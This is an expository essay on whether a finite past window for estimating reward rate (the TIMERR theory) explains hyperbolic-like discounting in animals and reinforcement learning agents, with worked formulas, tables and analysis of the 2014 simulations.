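# Can a Finite Past Window for Estimating Reward Rate Explain Hyperbolic-Like Discounting in AI Agents?

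## Exponential and hyperbolic discounting, and what a discount factor does

Temporal discounting is the fall in a reward's present value as its delay grows. Economists, psychologists and biologists have measured it in people and animals for decades. It is also standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. These agents usually discount exponentially, so each additional step of delay reduces a reward's present value by the same factor. But people, pigeons and rats mostly discount at a high rate over the first part of a delay and at a lower rate after that, and a hyperbola fits their choices better than an exponential curve does.

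An agent that has learned to maximise an exponentially discounted sum of rewards should, other things being equal, also discount exponentially when it chooses. If its choices fit a hyperbola instead, something other than the discounting in its objective must be causing the difference. One candidate is TIMERR, a theory from neuroscience. In *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*, Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2014) proposed that animals estimate their reward rate over a limited window of the past, then judge each new option by the reward rate it would give them over that window and the coming wait combined. Whether such a window could explain hyperbolic-looking choices in artificial agents depends on what a discount factor does in them, and on how much we can infer about an agent from its discounting curve.

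### Reward, return and value

A reinforcement learning problem proceeds in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action; it then receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. Its policy is the rule that links states to actions. The quantity it tries to maximise is the discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …,

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value function gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy.

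*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of a manager who decides each period whether to keep or replace a bus engine whose mileage is either low or high. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1 and leaves an even chance of high mileage next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2 and leaves it high. Replacement costs 0.5 and returns the mileage to low. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy is to replace the engine at high mileage, which makes the low-mileage state worth 5.34 and the high-mileage state worth 4.31. The 5.34 is the immediate reward of 1 plus 0.9 times 4.83, the average of the two values. This calculation uses the Bellman equation, the basis of most reinforcement learning, in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the following state. This form of the equation requires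 the same γ at every step, which only exponential discounting provides.

### A constant rate and a falling one

Exponential discounting multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by γ^t. The standard hyperbolic form multiplies it by 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces the exponentially discounted value by 10%, so the fraction remaining falls from 0.387 at nine steps to 0.349 at ten. With k = 1, the first step halves the hyperbolically discounted value, but the step from nine to ten reduces it by only about 9%, from 1/10 to 1/11 of the original. In continuous time, the proportional rate of decline is −ln γ at every delay for the exponential. For the hyperbola it is k/(1 + kt), which falls from k towards zero as delay grows. A curve is "hyperbolic-like" if its proportional rate of decline falls with delay, whether or not it has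 exactly this form.

Whether discounting is exponential or hyperbolic can change what an agent does even when nobody asks it to choose between two payments at different dates. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) place an agent in a small grid with six possible destinations at increasing distances. The nearest gives a reward of 40 or nothing, with equal odds, after a delay of one step. The next gives 70 or nothing, with the same odds, after three. An agent that maximises expected reward with exponential discounting and γ = 0.8 values these at 16 and 17.9, so it goes to the farther one. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the values are 10 and 8.75, so it goes to the nearer one. The other four destinations are worth less in both cases.

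### From choices to a curve

Experimenters infer a person's discounting function from choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. They look for the indifference point, at which the two are equally attractive. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* explains that most people prefer €20 now to €21 in a month, but prefer €200 in a month to €20 now, so they switch at some sum between €21 and €200. Experimenters can also fix the delayed reward and vary the immediate one. In *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, participants chose between $10 after a delay of up to 365 days and a smaller sum at once, and the program adjusted the immediate sum in steps of $0.50 until it reached the indifference point. A person who finds $6 now as good as $10 in 180 days has an apparent discounting function of 0.6 at that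 delay. Repeating the procedure at several delays gives the curve.

Rats and pigeons need training before their choices can be measured. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes a typical setup with two levers, one delivering a single food pellet immediately and the other delivering two pellets after three seconds. On many trials only one lever is available, so that the animal learns what each lever delivers. On choice trials both levers extend into the chamber, and the animal's first press counts as its choice.

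The discounting is "apparent" because the curve summarises choices. Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014), in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, trace the habit of treating the curve as a psychological function to the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote down the exponentially discounted sum of utilities in 1937. Samuelson called it arbitrary to assume that people maximise anything of that form. The psychologist George Ainslie later recast experiments on delayed food as a hyperbolic discounting function, which fit better but did not explain why animals choose that way or why one animal's curve is steeper than another's. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, is similarly cautious about what economists can infer from choices, because many different cognitive processes could produce the same ones.

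Two recent models show why it is hard to infer how an agent discounts from its choices. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that slower growth of a reward affects an agent's observed choices in the same way as faster discounting. Food spoils and money can earn interest, so an agent with a single discount rate for both will look more impatient about food. In the model in *It will be worth it, in the end* (Newall and Peacey, 2026), people discount at a constant rate but imagine the future only up to some horizon and ignore everything beyond it. If imagining a given stretch of time also takes less effort the further away it is, these people reverse their preferences much as a hyperbolic discounter would. Newall and Peacey have not yet tested this theoretical model, but it shows that we cannot infer the cause of a hyperbolic curve from the curve alone.

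### Preference reversals

Hyperbolic discounting attracted attention largely because it allows an agent to switch its preference between two rewards when both are delayed by the same additional time. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of choosing between $1 million now and $1.1 million tomorrow, and then between the same two sums in 365 and 366 days. Many people would take the $1 million in the first case and the $1.1 million in the second.

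Let t be the number of days before the smaller sum. An exponential discounter compares γ^t with 1.1γ^(t+1). Dividing both by γ^t leaves 1 against 1.1γ, and t has disappeared. If γ per day is above 1/1.1, about 0.909, the larger sum wins at every t; if γ is below that, it loses at every t. A hyperbolic discounter compares 1/(1 + kt) with 1.1/(1 + k(t + 1)), and prefers the larger sum when

1.1 > 1 + k/(1 + kt).

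This comparison still depends on t. With k = 1, the right-hand side is 2 at t = 0, so the agent chooses the smaller sum. The two sides are equal at t = 9, and the agent chooses the larger sum when t > 9. With k below 0.1, the agent prefers the larger sum at every t, so no reversal occurs. Whether a hyperbolic discounter reverses therefore depends on the pair of rewards as well as on the discount curve.

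The choices discussed so far are answers to questions put to an agent on one day. A dynamic reversal is a stronger condition, in which the agent chooses the larger, later reward in advance but switches to the smaller one as it gets close. Halevy distinguishes the two using three properties. Preferences are stationary if adding an equal delay to both options leaves their ranking unchanged. They are time-invariant if they depend only on the delay from the moment of choosing, not on the calendar date. They are time-consistent if the agent ranks the same two dated payments the same way whenever it considers them. Any two of these properties imply the third. A hyperbolic discounter fails stationarity, so it must also fail time invariance or time consistency. It reverses its earlier choices only if it fails time consistency.

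Delay is usually measured from the time of each decision. Under that assumption, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind, a result that Fedus and colleagues credit to the economist Robert Strotz. But an agent can instead discount rewards by their distance from a fixed starting date. It will then wait on day 365 exactly as it planned on day 0, even with the same hyperbolic discount function. Moghimi and colleagues build agents of this sort, whose policy depends on the time as well as the state.

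Evidence from people suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Halevy asked university students to choose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later, with the earlier payment due either immediately or in four weeks, and then asked them again four weeks later. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, more than half were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the students who went back on their earlier choices had shown no static reversal. Dynamic reversals do occur. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* cites an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which people chose healthy snacks more often a week ahead than on the day. The same review lists several studies that challenge the hyperbolic account of such reversals. A hyperbolic curve measured on one day is therefore weak evidence that an agent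 will break its plans later.

### What γ stands for

According to Moghimi and colleagues, a discount factor can encode a time preference, model an unknown end to the task, or stabilize learning. The formula is the same in all three uses, but a hyperbolic-looking choice would mean something different in each.

According to Rawat, economists have generally treated the discount factor as part of a person's preferences since Tjalling Koopmans derived exponential discounting in 1960 from axioms, chiefly stationarity and a preference for earlier rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, note that the factor γ translates into an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step, or about 11% for γ = 0.9. If a designer chooses γ to express a preference, an agent that chooses hyperbolically has departed from its specification.

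Under the termination reading, the agent has no preference for earlier rewards, but the episode may end before a reward arrives, for example because someone switches a robot off or an engine fails. Suppose this happens with probability 1 − γ at every step. Then the agent collects a reward t steps away with probability γ^t, and the expected undiscounted sum of its rewards equals the discounted return. With γ = 0.9, an episode lasts ten steps on average. Fedus and colleagues write γ = e^(−λ), where λ is the hazard rate, and point out that this assumes the agent knows the hazard rate and the rate stays constant. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a single γ misdescribes any environment in which the risk of termination depends on the agent's state or actions. Hyperbolic choices could then be a sensible response to a risk that γ describes badly.

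In practice, γ is often used for computational convenience, because it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and makes repeated Bellman updates converge. Tannira and Bettencourt describe it as mostly a setting that reinforcement learning researchers choose for such reasons. The doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that agents built on neural networks generally perform more stably with γ below 1, even when the task involves no discounting. Someone may therefore train a game-playing agent with γ = 0.99 while caring only about the final score.

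Discounting in language models resembles the economist's picture even less. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training them set γ = 1. In many set-ups the model receives one reward when its answer is complete, so with γ = 1 a long correct answer is rewarded as much as a short one. When developers lower γ for agents that act over many turns, they push the agents to finish in fewer turns. *GEM* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small language model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 from higher-or-lower feedback. Smaller values of γ drove it towards the five or six turns that binary search needs. Finishing quickly was the right strategy in that game, but *ProCredit* (2026) finds that on harder tasks discounting acts as a "length tax". With γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful five-turn attempt gets 0.81 of the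 final reward as credit, while the first turn of a successful ten-turn attempt gets only 0.63, so the model learns to stop early and loses accuracy on problems that require the extra steps.

In these cases, each step is a word or a turn, so γ doesn't set a discount for a day or a month. Training with γ = 1 doesn't give a model a rate for trading $10 today against $11 next week, so γ is a poor candidate for explaining the hyperbolic choices that researchers have reported in some language models.

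Some agents do not use γ. Average-reward reinforcement learning maximises the long-run reward per step, which is the total over n steps divided by n, as n grows without limit. In every three periods, the bus manager who replaces the engine at high mileage earns 1 in each of the two at low mileage and pays 0.5 in the other, for an average of 0.5 per period. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) notes that a discounted objective gives more weight to early outcomes, whereas the average weights all times equally. Delay still matters to an average-reward agent because it could have earned its average elsewhere during each step it spends waiting, a loss known as the opportunity cost of time.

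### What a past window would have to deliver

TIMERR also starts from reward per unit time, but over a finite stretch of experience. To explain hyperbolic-like discounting, it has to produce a curve whose proportional rate of decline falls as delay increases, without assuming a hyperbola. Steepness is a harder test, because a theory that ties k to the length of the window must predict how the curve changes with the window, whereas an experimenter can always choose k afterwards to match the data. For TIMERR to explain discounting in an artificial agent, the agent must also have such a window, either built in by its designers or acquired in training, and the window must influence choices that γ already governs.

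An agent can have a hyperbolic discount curve and still keep to its plans, so explaining the curve is not enough to explain preference reversals over time. The theory also has to specify what the agent re-estimates as time passes, and whether a reversal results from the curve itself or from the agent forgetting part of its past before it chooses again.

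## How a finite past window yields a hyperbolic discounting function

Namboodiri and colleagues derive a hyperbolic discount function in TIMERR (Training-Integrated Maximized Estimation of Reinforcement Rate) rather than building one in. They start with an animal that tries to collect reward as fast as it can, and get the hyperbola by limiting how much of its past the animal considers.

### The rule with complete memory

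Suppose an animal faces a series of choices between rewards of known size and delay. After each choice it must wait for its reward before it can choose again, and it doesn't know what later trials will offer. It does remember how much reward, R, it has collected so far, and how much time, T, has passed. If it takes an option that pays r after a delay t, then by the end of the wait it will have collected R + r in a time T + t. The rule is to take the option with the largest

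(R + r)/(T + t).

An animal that has collected 10 units in 100 seconds might have to choose between 2 units after 5 seconds and 5 units after 30 seconds. The smaller reward would bring its average to 12/105, or 0.114 per second, and the larger one to 15/130, or 0.115, so it takes the larger reward. If it had collected 1 unit in 10 seconds, its average so far would be the same, but the two options would give 3/15 and 6/40, or 0.2 and 0.15, and it would take the smaller reward. The extra 25 seconds of waiting matter less when the animal averages them with a longer past, so an animal with complete memory becomes more patient as a session goes on. In their review of the same year, Namboodiri and colleagues show the same switch in an agent that has not yet earned anything.

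Namboodiri and colleagues overstate how well this rule works when they write that, in an environment whose statistics don't change, it gives the highest reward rate achievable after any number of trials. On the first trial R and T are both zero, so the animal takes the option with the largest r/t. Suppose this trial offers 1 unit after 1 second or 5 units after 10 seconds, and the next offers only a 100-second wait with no reward. An animal following the rule gets 1 unit in 101 seconds, but it would have got 5 units in 110 seconds by choosing the larger reward.

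Such early mistakes matter less as a session gets longer. Once T is much larger than any single delay, T + t is nearly the same for every option, and the rule amounts to maximising r minus the reward the animal would normally earn in time t. Maximising this difference does lead to the best long-run rate. The idea is older than TIMERR. In their reply to reviewers of *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, a later paper from the same laboratory, Sutlief, Walters and colleagues trace it to work McNamara published in 1982.

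### Why the window is finite

Namboodiri and colleagues give three reasons why a real animal would not average over its whole past. Environments change, so old rewards may be a poor guide to what the animal could earn now. Integrating over an arbitrarily long history is computationally implausible. And an animal cannot survive indefinitely without food, even if a very long wait would give the best average, as in their example of a choice between 10 units of food in 0.1 day and 100,000 units in 100 days.

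Changing environments are the most convincing of these reasons, and they affect artificial agents as much as animals. The computational argument is weaker, because the complete-memory rule needs only two running totals, R and T. A window with a sharp edge needs more storage than that, since the agent has to know when each reward arrived in order to drop it at the right moment. (A memory that fades gradually avoids this problem.)

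A finite window does not address the real constraint of starvation in this example. The distant option yields 1,000 units per day of delay and the near one yields 100. If the animal normally earns 100 units a day, then whatever the length of the window, taking the near option leaves its average at 100 and taking the distant one raises it. An animal following the finite-window rule would therefore choose to wait 100 days, and starve. A short window protects an animal only if the nearer option also yields more per unit of its own delay.

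With a finite window, T is no longer the time since the session began. It is a fixed length of recent experience, and the agent estimates its reward rate, a, over that length. The window then holds aT units of reward, and the agent takes the option with the largest

(aT + r)/(T + t),

provided that this is larger than a. If no option passes that test, the agent does better to refuse them all, where the task allows it.

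### The value of a delayed reward

The discount curve follows from asking which immediate reward, S, the agent would treat as equal to r after a delay t. The two are equal if they lead to the same average:

(aT + S)/T = (aT + r)/(T + t).

Subtracting a from both sides gives

S/T = (r − at)/(T + t),

and multiplying by T gives the theory's central formula,

S = (r − at)/(1 + t/T).

Dividing S by r gives the apparent discounting function. When a = 0, this function is 1/(1 + t/T), the standard hyperbola with k = 1/T. An agent with a shorter window discounts more steeply, and the model has no separate parameter for patience.

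The numerator is the reward minus the opportunity cost of waiting, which is a times t. The denominator comes from the longer averaging period. The agent averages an immediate reward over a period of length T, but averages the net gain from a delayed reward over T + t. If the delay equals the window, the period doubles and the net gain counts for half as much.

With r = 10, a = 0.1 and T = 10, a reward delayed by 10 has an opportunity cost of 1, which leaves 9. Dividing by the denominator, 2, gives a present value of 4.5. At a delay of 40, the opportunity cost is 4 and the denominator is 5, so the present value is 1.2.

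In *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for an agent that meets the same option repeatedly. The outside time τ replaces T, and the reward rate during that time replaces a. They call the value lost through dividing by the denominator an apportionment cost. It equals the difference between what the agent would earn, over a time equal to the delay, by always taking the option and by never taking it. In the example with a delay of 10, always taking the option would give 11 units every 20 time units, or 0.55 per time unit, while never taking it would give 0.1. Over 10 time units, the apportionment cost is therefore 4.5. Together with the opportunity cost of 1, it accounts for the fall in value from 10 to 4.5.

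Their agent has a clear reason to divide by 1 + t/τ, because it spends a time τ elsewhere before each new encounter, so a longer delay means fewer encounters. The reason is less clear for a past window. The agent has already earned the aT units in the window, and it keeps them whichever option it takes. If it faces a single choice and will earn reward at rate a afterwards, it maximises its total reward by choosing the option with the largest r − at, which involves no division. Namboodiri and colleagues defend using the past as a model of the near future, since the agent cannot see the future and recent conditions are likely to continue. That justifies estimating a from the past, but it doesn't by itself justify averaging the new reward with rewards already collected.

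An example from Namboodiri and colleagues shows how much the denominator can matter. An animal that usually earns 1 unit an hour can choose between 2 units after 1 hour and 20 units after 15 hours. The table gives the value of each option for four windows.

| Past window | 2 units after 1 hour | 20 units after 15 hours | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | 5 | 20 units |
| 10 hours | 0.91 | 2 | 20 units |
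| 2.5 hours | 0.71 | 0.71 | Either |
| 1 hour | 0.50 | 0.31 | 2 units |

Over 15 hours, the animal gets 20 units if it chooses the larger reward. If it chooses the smaller one, it gets 16, with 2 from the reward itself and 14 from the remaining 14 hours. The animal with a one-hour window therefore chooses the option that earns less. Namboodiri and colleagues argue that this could still be the right choice for an animal that needs at least 2 units in every 10 hours to stay healthy. But the formula doesn't include that need, so evolution or learning would have to set the window to a length that suits it.

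As T grows without limit, the formula becomes r − at, a straight line, so the hyperbolic part of the curve exists only because the window is finite. As T shrinks towards zero, the agent comes closer to judging each option only by its own reward rate, r/t, and ignoring its past.

Namboodiri and colleagues describe the best value of T only qualitatively. They expect the window to be shorter than the time over which the environment changes. It should also be short where rewards are plentiful or vary little, since a longer average would then improve the estimate only slightly, and it should be longer when typical delays are long. This flexibility makes the theory plausible for animals that live in different conditions, but it also weakens the theory's predictions, because T is as free a parameter as k unless someone can measure or set it separately.

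### When the curve is hyperbolic-like

Changing a and T alters the curve's height and shape. The next table keeps r = 10 and adds the proportional rate of decline per unit of delay.

| a | T | Value at delay 10 | Value at delay 40 | Rate of decline at delay 0 | At delay 10 | At delay 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.110 | 0.061 | 0.037 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
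| 0.1 | 100 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 0.0200 | 0.0202 | 0.0238 |

With a = 0 there is no opportunity cost, and the curve is a pure hyperbola. With a = 0.1 and the same window of 10, the values are lower, but the rate of decline still falls over these delays. Lengthening the window to 100 makes the agent much more patient, but the rate of decline now rises with delay, so the curve is no longer hyperbolic-like.

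The reason is that the rate of decline has two parts:

a/(r − at) + 1/(T + t).

The part on the right comes from the denominator of the value formula and falls as the delay grows. The part on the left comes from the opportunity cost, which takes a growing share of what remains of the reward, so it rises. At a delay of zero, the fall outweighs the rise only if a/r is less than 1/T, which means

r > aT.

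The rate of decline falls at first only if the offered reward is larger than the total reward in the window. When T = 10, the window holds 1 unit, well below the offer of 10. When T = 100, it holds 10 units, which equals the offer, so the rate of decline rises from the start.

Even when the condition holds, the curve is hyperbolic-like only up to a delay of (r − aT)/(2a). With T = 10 this is a delay of 45. After that the reward loses value at an increasing proportional rate, and it becomes worthless at

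t = r/a,

which is 100 in this example for any window. By then the agent would expect to earn 10 units elsewhere. At longer delays the value is negative, and the agent should refuse the reward. The standard hyperbola never reaches zero, so it cannot describe an agent that turns down a reward because the wait is too long.

Namboodiri and colleagues describe their curve as a hyperbola minus a constant. This is correct, because the value formula can also take the form

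S = (r + aT)/(1 + t/T) − aT.

With T = 100, the value is 20/(1 + t/100) − 10. Plotted against delay, it bends like a hyperbola. But subtracting 10 from every point removes a larger fraction of the low values than of the high ones, so the proportional decline no longer slows as the delay grows. A curve can therefore have a hyperbolic formula without the slowing proportional decline that defines hyperbolic-like discounting.

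The condition r > aT requires the window T to be shorter than r/a, the time in which the agent would normally earn a reward of size r. A rat that earns a pellet every 30 seconds on average, and has to value an offer of two pellets, would need a window shorter than one minute. If all of an agent's rewards are the same size as the offer, the window must contain fewer than one of them on average. The agent would then often find no reward in its window and estimate its reward rate as zero. Namboodiri and colleagues list unreliable estimates as a disadvantage of short windows. So the windows that give the theory its hyperbolic-like curve may be too short to give a good estimate of a, unless the offer is large compared with the agent's usual rewards.

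The same condition shows why complete memory would not produce lasting hyperbolic-like discounting. With complete memory, aT equals R, the total reward collected so far. Once R exceeds the size of the offer, the condition fails, and it continues to fail as the agent collects more.

Both the cutoff at r/a and the condition on the window assume that the agent earns nothing else while it waits. Namboodiri and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent receive a fraction f of its usual income during the delay. The opportunity cost then falls to (1 − f)at, and the condition becomes r > (1 − f)aT. If f = 1, the opportunity cost disappears and the value is r/(1 + t/T), a pure hyperbola for a window of any length. A person who can work as usual while waiting a month for a payment is closer to this case than a rat that must stay at a lever until its food arrives.

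The estimate a can also change an agent's preference when its options and its window stay the same. Suppose an agent with T = 10 can choose either 4 units after a delay of 5 or 10 units after a delay of 25. If it has recently earned nothing, the values are 2.67 and 2.86, and it takes the larger reward. If it has been earning 0.1 per unit of time, the values are 2.33 and 2.14, and it takes the smaller reward. A run of good luck can therefore make the agent look more impatient. An observer who fitted one discount rate to all of its choices would find them inconsistent, even though the agent followed the same rule throughout.

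### Larger rewards and losses

Economists and psychologists have found that people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, a pattern known as the magnitude effect. A standard hyperbola cannot reproduce it with a single k. In TIMERR it follows from the apparent discounting function,

S/r = (1 − at/r)/(1 + t/T),

in which the opportunity cost appears as a fraction of the reward. Waiting 40 time units costs 4 units of income when a = 0.1, whether the reward at the end is 10 or 100. With T = 10, a reward of 10 keeps 12% of its value at that delay, a reward of 20 keeps 16%, and a reward of 100 keeps 19.2%. The fraction approaches 20% as the reward grows, which is the value of the pure hyperbola.

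The effect therefore depends on opportunity cost and would disappear if a were zero. It would also disappear if an experimenter multiplied every reward in the environment by the same number, because a would grow in proportion to r. The theory predicts a magnitude effect only when one reward is larger relative to what the agent has recently earned.

People also tend to discount gains more steeply than losses of the same size, which is called the sign effect. For a loss, r is negative, so subtracting the opportunity cost makes the loss larger. With a = 0.1 and T = 10, a gain of 10 at a delay of 40 has a value of 1.2, or 12% of its original size, while a loss of 10 at the same delay has a value of −2.8, or 28%.

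The dividing line for losses is also aT. The agent prefers to postpone losses larger than this and to take smaller ones at once. With T = 100, aT is 10 units. A loss of 20 shrinks to 17.1 at a delay of 40, but a loss of 5 grows to 6.4, because the agent would give up 4 units of income by waiting, which outweighs the benefit of postponing such a small loss. Namboodiri and colleagues note that larger losses are also discounted more steeply than smaller ones, the opposite of the pattern for gains.

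All these predictions reverse if the agent has recently lost more than it has gained, so that a is negative. Waiting then spares the agent further losses. With a = −0.1 and T = 10, a gain of 10 at a delay of 40 is worth 2.8, and a loss of 10 is worth −1.2. These reversals distinguish TIMERR from a theory that gives gains and losses separate discount rates.

Namboodiri and colleagues extend the theory to time perception by postulating that an animal represents a delay t as a subjective duration. They assume that value per unit of subjective time equals r/t − a, the amount by which the option's reward rate exceeds the usual rate. The subjective duration is then t/(1 + t/T), which never exceeds T. With a window of 10, delays of 40 and 50 feel like 8 and 8.3, so an animal with a short window should have trouble telling long delays apart. The choice rule does not depend on this postulate, so an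 artificial agent that counts time steps exactly could still discount according to the formula.

### The 2014 simulations

To show the advantage of taking the past into account, Namboodiri and colleagues used simulations to compare the complete-memory rule with hyperbolic discounting, exponential discounting and the β–δ model, which applies one extra penalty to any delayed reward and otherwise discounts exponentially. They tuned the parameters of the three alternatives to give the best performance.

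One simulation had three options: 10 cents after 100 seconds, a loss of 1 cent after 1 second, and $5. In each trial, the agent had to take one of two options drawn at random. Each agent completed 100 trials, and the researchers repeated the simulation ten times. Agents using the complete-memory rule earned reward more than ten times as fast as agents using any other rule.

The difference came from the roughly one-third of trials that offered only the 10 cents and the 1-cent loss. The rival agents took the 10 cents and waited 100 seconds. The agent with complete memory accepted the loss and used the 99 seconds it saved to reach more trials with $5 on offer. Tuning how steeply the rivals discounted could not have helped them, because they multiplied each outcome by a positive number, so a gain always had a higher value than a loss.

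The other simulation allowed an agent to wait for something better. Four options appeared at random, each an average of 0.2 times per unit of time: 0.1 units of reward after a delay of 100, 0.0001 after 2, 5 after 2, and 5 after 150. The hyperbolic agent earned 0.0465 per unit of time, and the exponential and β–δ agents earned 0.0490. The complete-memory rule again did better, but it was the only one that could refuse an offer. The other agents gave every reward a positive value, so they had to take something whenever anything was available.

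Each option is available in about 18% of time steps. An agent that accepts only the 5 units after a delay of 2 would wait about 4.5 steps for each offer and earn about 0.77 per step. An agent that can't refuse, but always takes this option when it is available, would earn between 0.045 and 0.052 per step, depending on how it ranks the other three. All three rivals' results fall in that range, so nearly all of their disadvantage comes from being unable to refuse rather than from the shape of their discount curves.

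A reinforcement learning agent that maximises a discounted return has neither handicap. Its return includes the rewards of later trials, so a long wait lowers the return by postponing them. In the simulation with three options, an agent with γ = 0.99 per second would accept the 1-cent loss if it expected later trials to be worth more than about 7 cents, discounted to the end of the current trial. They would be worth far more than that, because two trials out of three offer $5.

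The same is true when the agent can refuse. With γ = 0.99 per time step, an agent that holds out for the 5 units after a delay of 2 can expect a discounted return of about 75. If it accepted the 5 units after a delay of 150, its return would be about 18, including everything it could earn afterwards, so it would refuse that option and the other two poor ones. This agent discounts exponentially and has no past window, but it behaves almost exactly as the complete-memory rule recommends because it accounts for its continuation value, the return it expects once it is free to act again.

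The simulations therefore support a fair criticism of rules that value each trial in isolation, as psychologists usually do when they fit discount curves to choices. They are not evidence that TIMERR would outperform a trained reinforcement learning agent. They also don't test the finite window, because the best-performing rule used the entire history from the start of the session.

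## Which features of the window and the decision rule matter

TIMERR uses the past window in two separate ways. The agent estimates its usual reward rate, a, over the last T units of time, then adds T to the delay t when it calculates the average reward rate each option would give. An agent could instead keep a finite record of the past without dividing by T + t, or estimate a over one length of time and use a different length in the denominator. Comparing agents that treat a wait differently shows which use of the window produces the hyperbola, and whether the same use makes an agent break its plans.

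### Four ways of counting a wait

Suppose an agent has been earning reward at a steady rate a. It can now have a reward r after a delay t, during which it will earn nothing else. As before, its subjective value S is the immediate reward it would treat as equal to the delayed one. Four agents with the same past can each assign the delayed reward a different S.

The stretching agent follows TIMERR. Its window begins T units before the decision and extends until the reward arrives, so it covers T + t. This gives the formula

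S = (r − at)/(1 + t/T).

The sliding agent has a window of fixed width T that moves forward with it, and it judges an option by the average in the window when the reward arrives. If t is less than T, the window then holds the reward, t units of empty waiting and only the last T − t units of the earlier period. An immediate reward would leave the whole earlier period in view, so the two are equal if

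(aT + S)/T = (a(T − t) + r)/T,

which gives S = r − at. Once t exceeds T, every old reward has left the window. The right-hand side becomes r/T, and S stays at r − aT however long the wait.

The leaky agent keeps a running average that fades gradually. Over an empty stretch of length t the average shrinks by a factor e^(−t/T), and a reward of r raises it by r/T. This agent also reads its average at delivery, so

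a + S/T = ae^(−t/T) + r/T,

and S = r − aT(1 − e^(−t/T)).

The subtracting agent takes a off r for each unit of waiting instead of projecting an average, so S = r − at for every delay t.

The table gives the values calculated from these rules when r = 10 and a = 0.1. They were not measured in any animal or program.

| Agent | Subjective value | Delay 10, T = 10 | Delay 40, T = 10 | Delay 40, T = 1,000 |
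|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching | (r − at)/(1 + t/T) | 4.5 | 1.2 | 5.77 |
| Sliding | r − at up to t = T, then r − aT | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Leaky | r − aT(1 − e^(−t/T)) | 9.37 | 9.02 | 6.08 |
| Subtracting | r − at | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Only the stretching agent's value has the hyperbolic denominator. With T = 10, a delay of 40 reduces the reward's value by 88% for the stretching agent and by about 10% for the sliding and leaky agents. Waiting without reward can lower the value for those two by at most aT, or 1 unit, because it can only erase their record of past earnings. They would value the reward at about 9 whether the delay was 40 or 4,000.

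The agents differ most when they have recently earned nothing (a = 0). The stretching agent then values the reward at 5 after a delay of 10 and at 2 after a delay of 40, while the other three value it at 10 at every delay. Two of those three have a finite memory of length T, so a finite memory is not enough to produce discounting. The hyperbola appears because the stretching agent adds the wait to its window, though it could equally well have replaced the oldest part of the window with the wait.

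Another way to see this is to rewrite the stretching agent's value as

S = r − bt, where b = (aT + r)/(T + t).

This is the subtracting agent's rule, but with a different rate, b, subtracted for each unit of time. b is the average reward rate the agent would have after taking the offer, so it includes the offered reward. It falls from 0.55 at a delay of 10 to 0.22 at a delay of 40, and it stays above zero even when the agent has nothing else to do. In the repeated encounters that Sutlief and colleagues analyse, the agent actually earns reward at rate b.

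All four values approach r − at as T grows, some from below and some from above. At a delay of 40, lengthening the window from 10 to 1,000 raises the stretching agent's value from 1.2 to 5.77 and lowers the sliding agent's from 9 to 6. The prediction that agents with longer past windows are more patient therefore depends on dividing by T + t. An agent that judged options by the level of an ordinary running average would become less patient as its memory lengthened.

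However, the leaky agent's curve can meet the definition of hyperbolic-like discounting. With T = 10, its proportional rate of decline falls from 0.010 at a delay of zero to 0.004 at 10 and 0.0002 at 40. This happens whenever r is larger than aT, which is also a condition for the stretching agent. But the curve declines exponentially towards a floor of r − aT, whereas the standard hyperbola keeps falling towards zero. If r equals aT, the floor is zero and the leaky agent discounts exponentially, with S = re^(−t/T). If r is smaller than aT, the proportional decline speeds up with delay. Gradual forgetting can produce a flattening curve, but only in an agent that has been earning, and only for part of the reward's value.

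### What the authors say about fading memories

Namboodiri and colleagues describe a sharp-edged window, with perfect recall up to T and complete forgetting beyond it, as the simplest case. They think it more realistic that an animal's chance of remembering a reward falls continuously with the reward's age. For such a memory, they define T as twice the average age of what the animal remembers. The factor of two makes this definition agree with the sharp window, whose contents are on average T/2 old.

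They also consider an animal that updates its estimate using only the size and time of the latest reward, and argue that its memory has to fade exponentially. Each reward r raises the estimate by 2r/T, and a time t without reward multiplies it by e^(−2t/T). Namboodiri and colleagues therefore call T an "effective" duration in their 2014 review.

This memory fades twice as fast as the leaky agent's, but the more important difference is how the animal uses it. Namboodiri and colleagues use the fading average to estimate a and keep (aT + r)/(T + t) as the decision rule, so their animal is still a stretching agent, with a hyperbolic denominator. If it judged options by the level of the same fading average at delivery, it would value the reward of 10 at 9.57 after a delay of 10 and at 9.50 after a delay of 40. The theory therefore still holds when a fading memory replaces a sharp one, but only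 because they specify the division by T + t separately from the memory.

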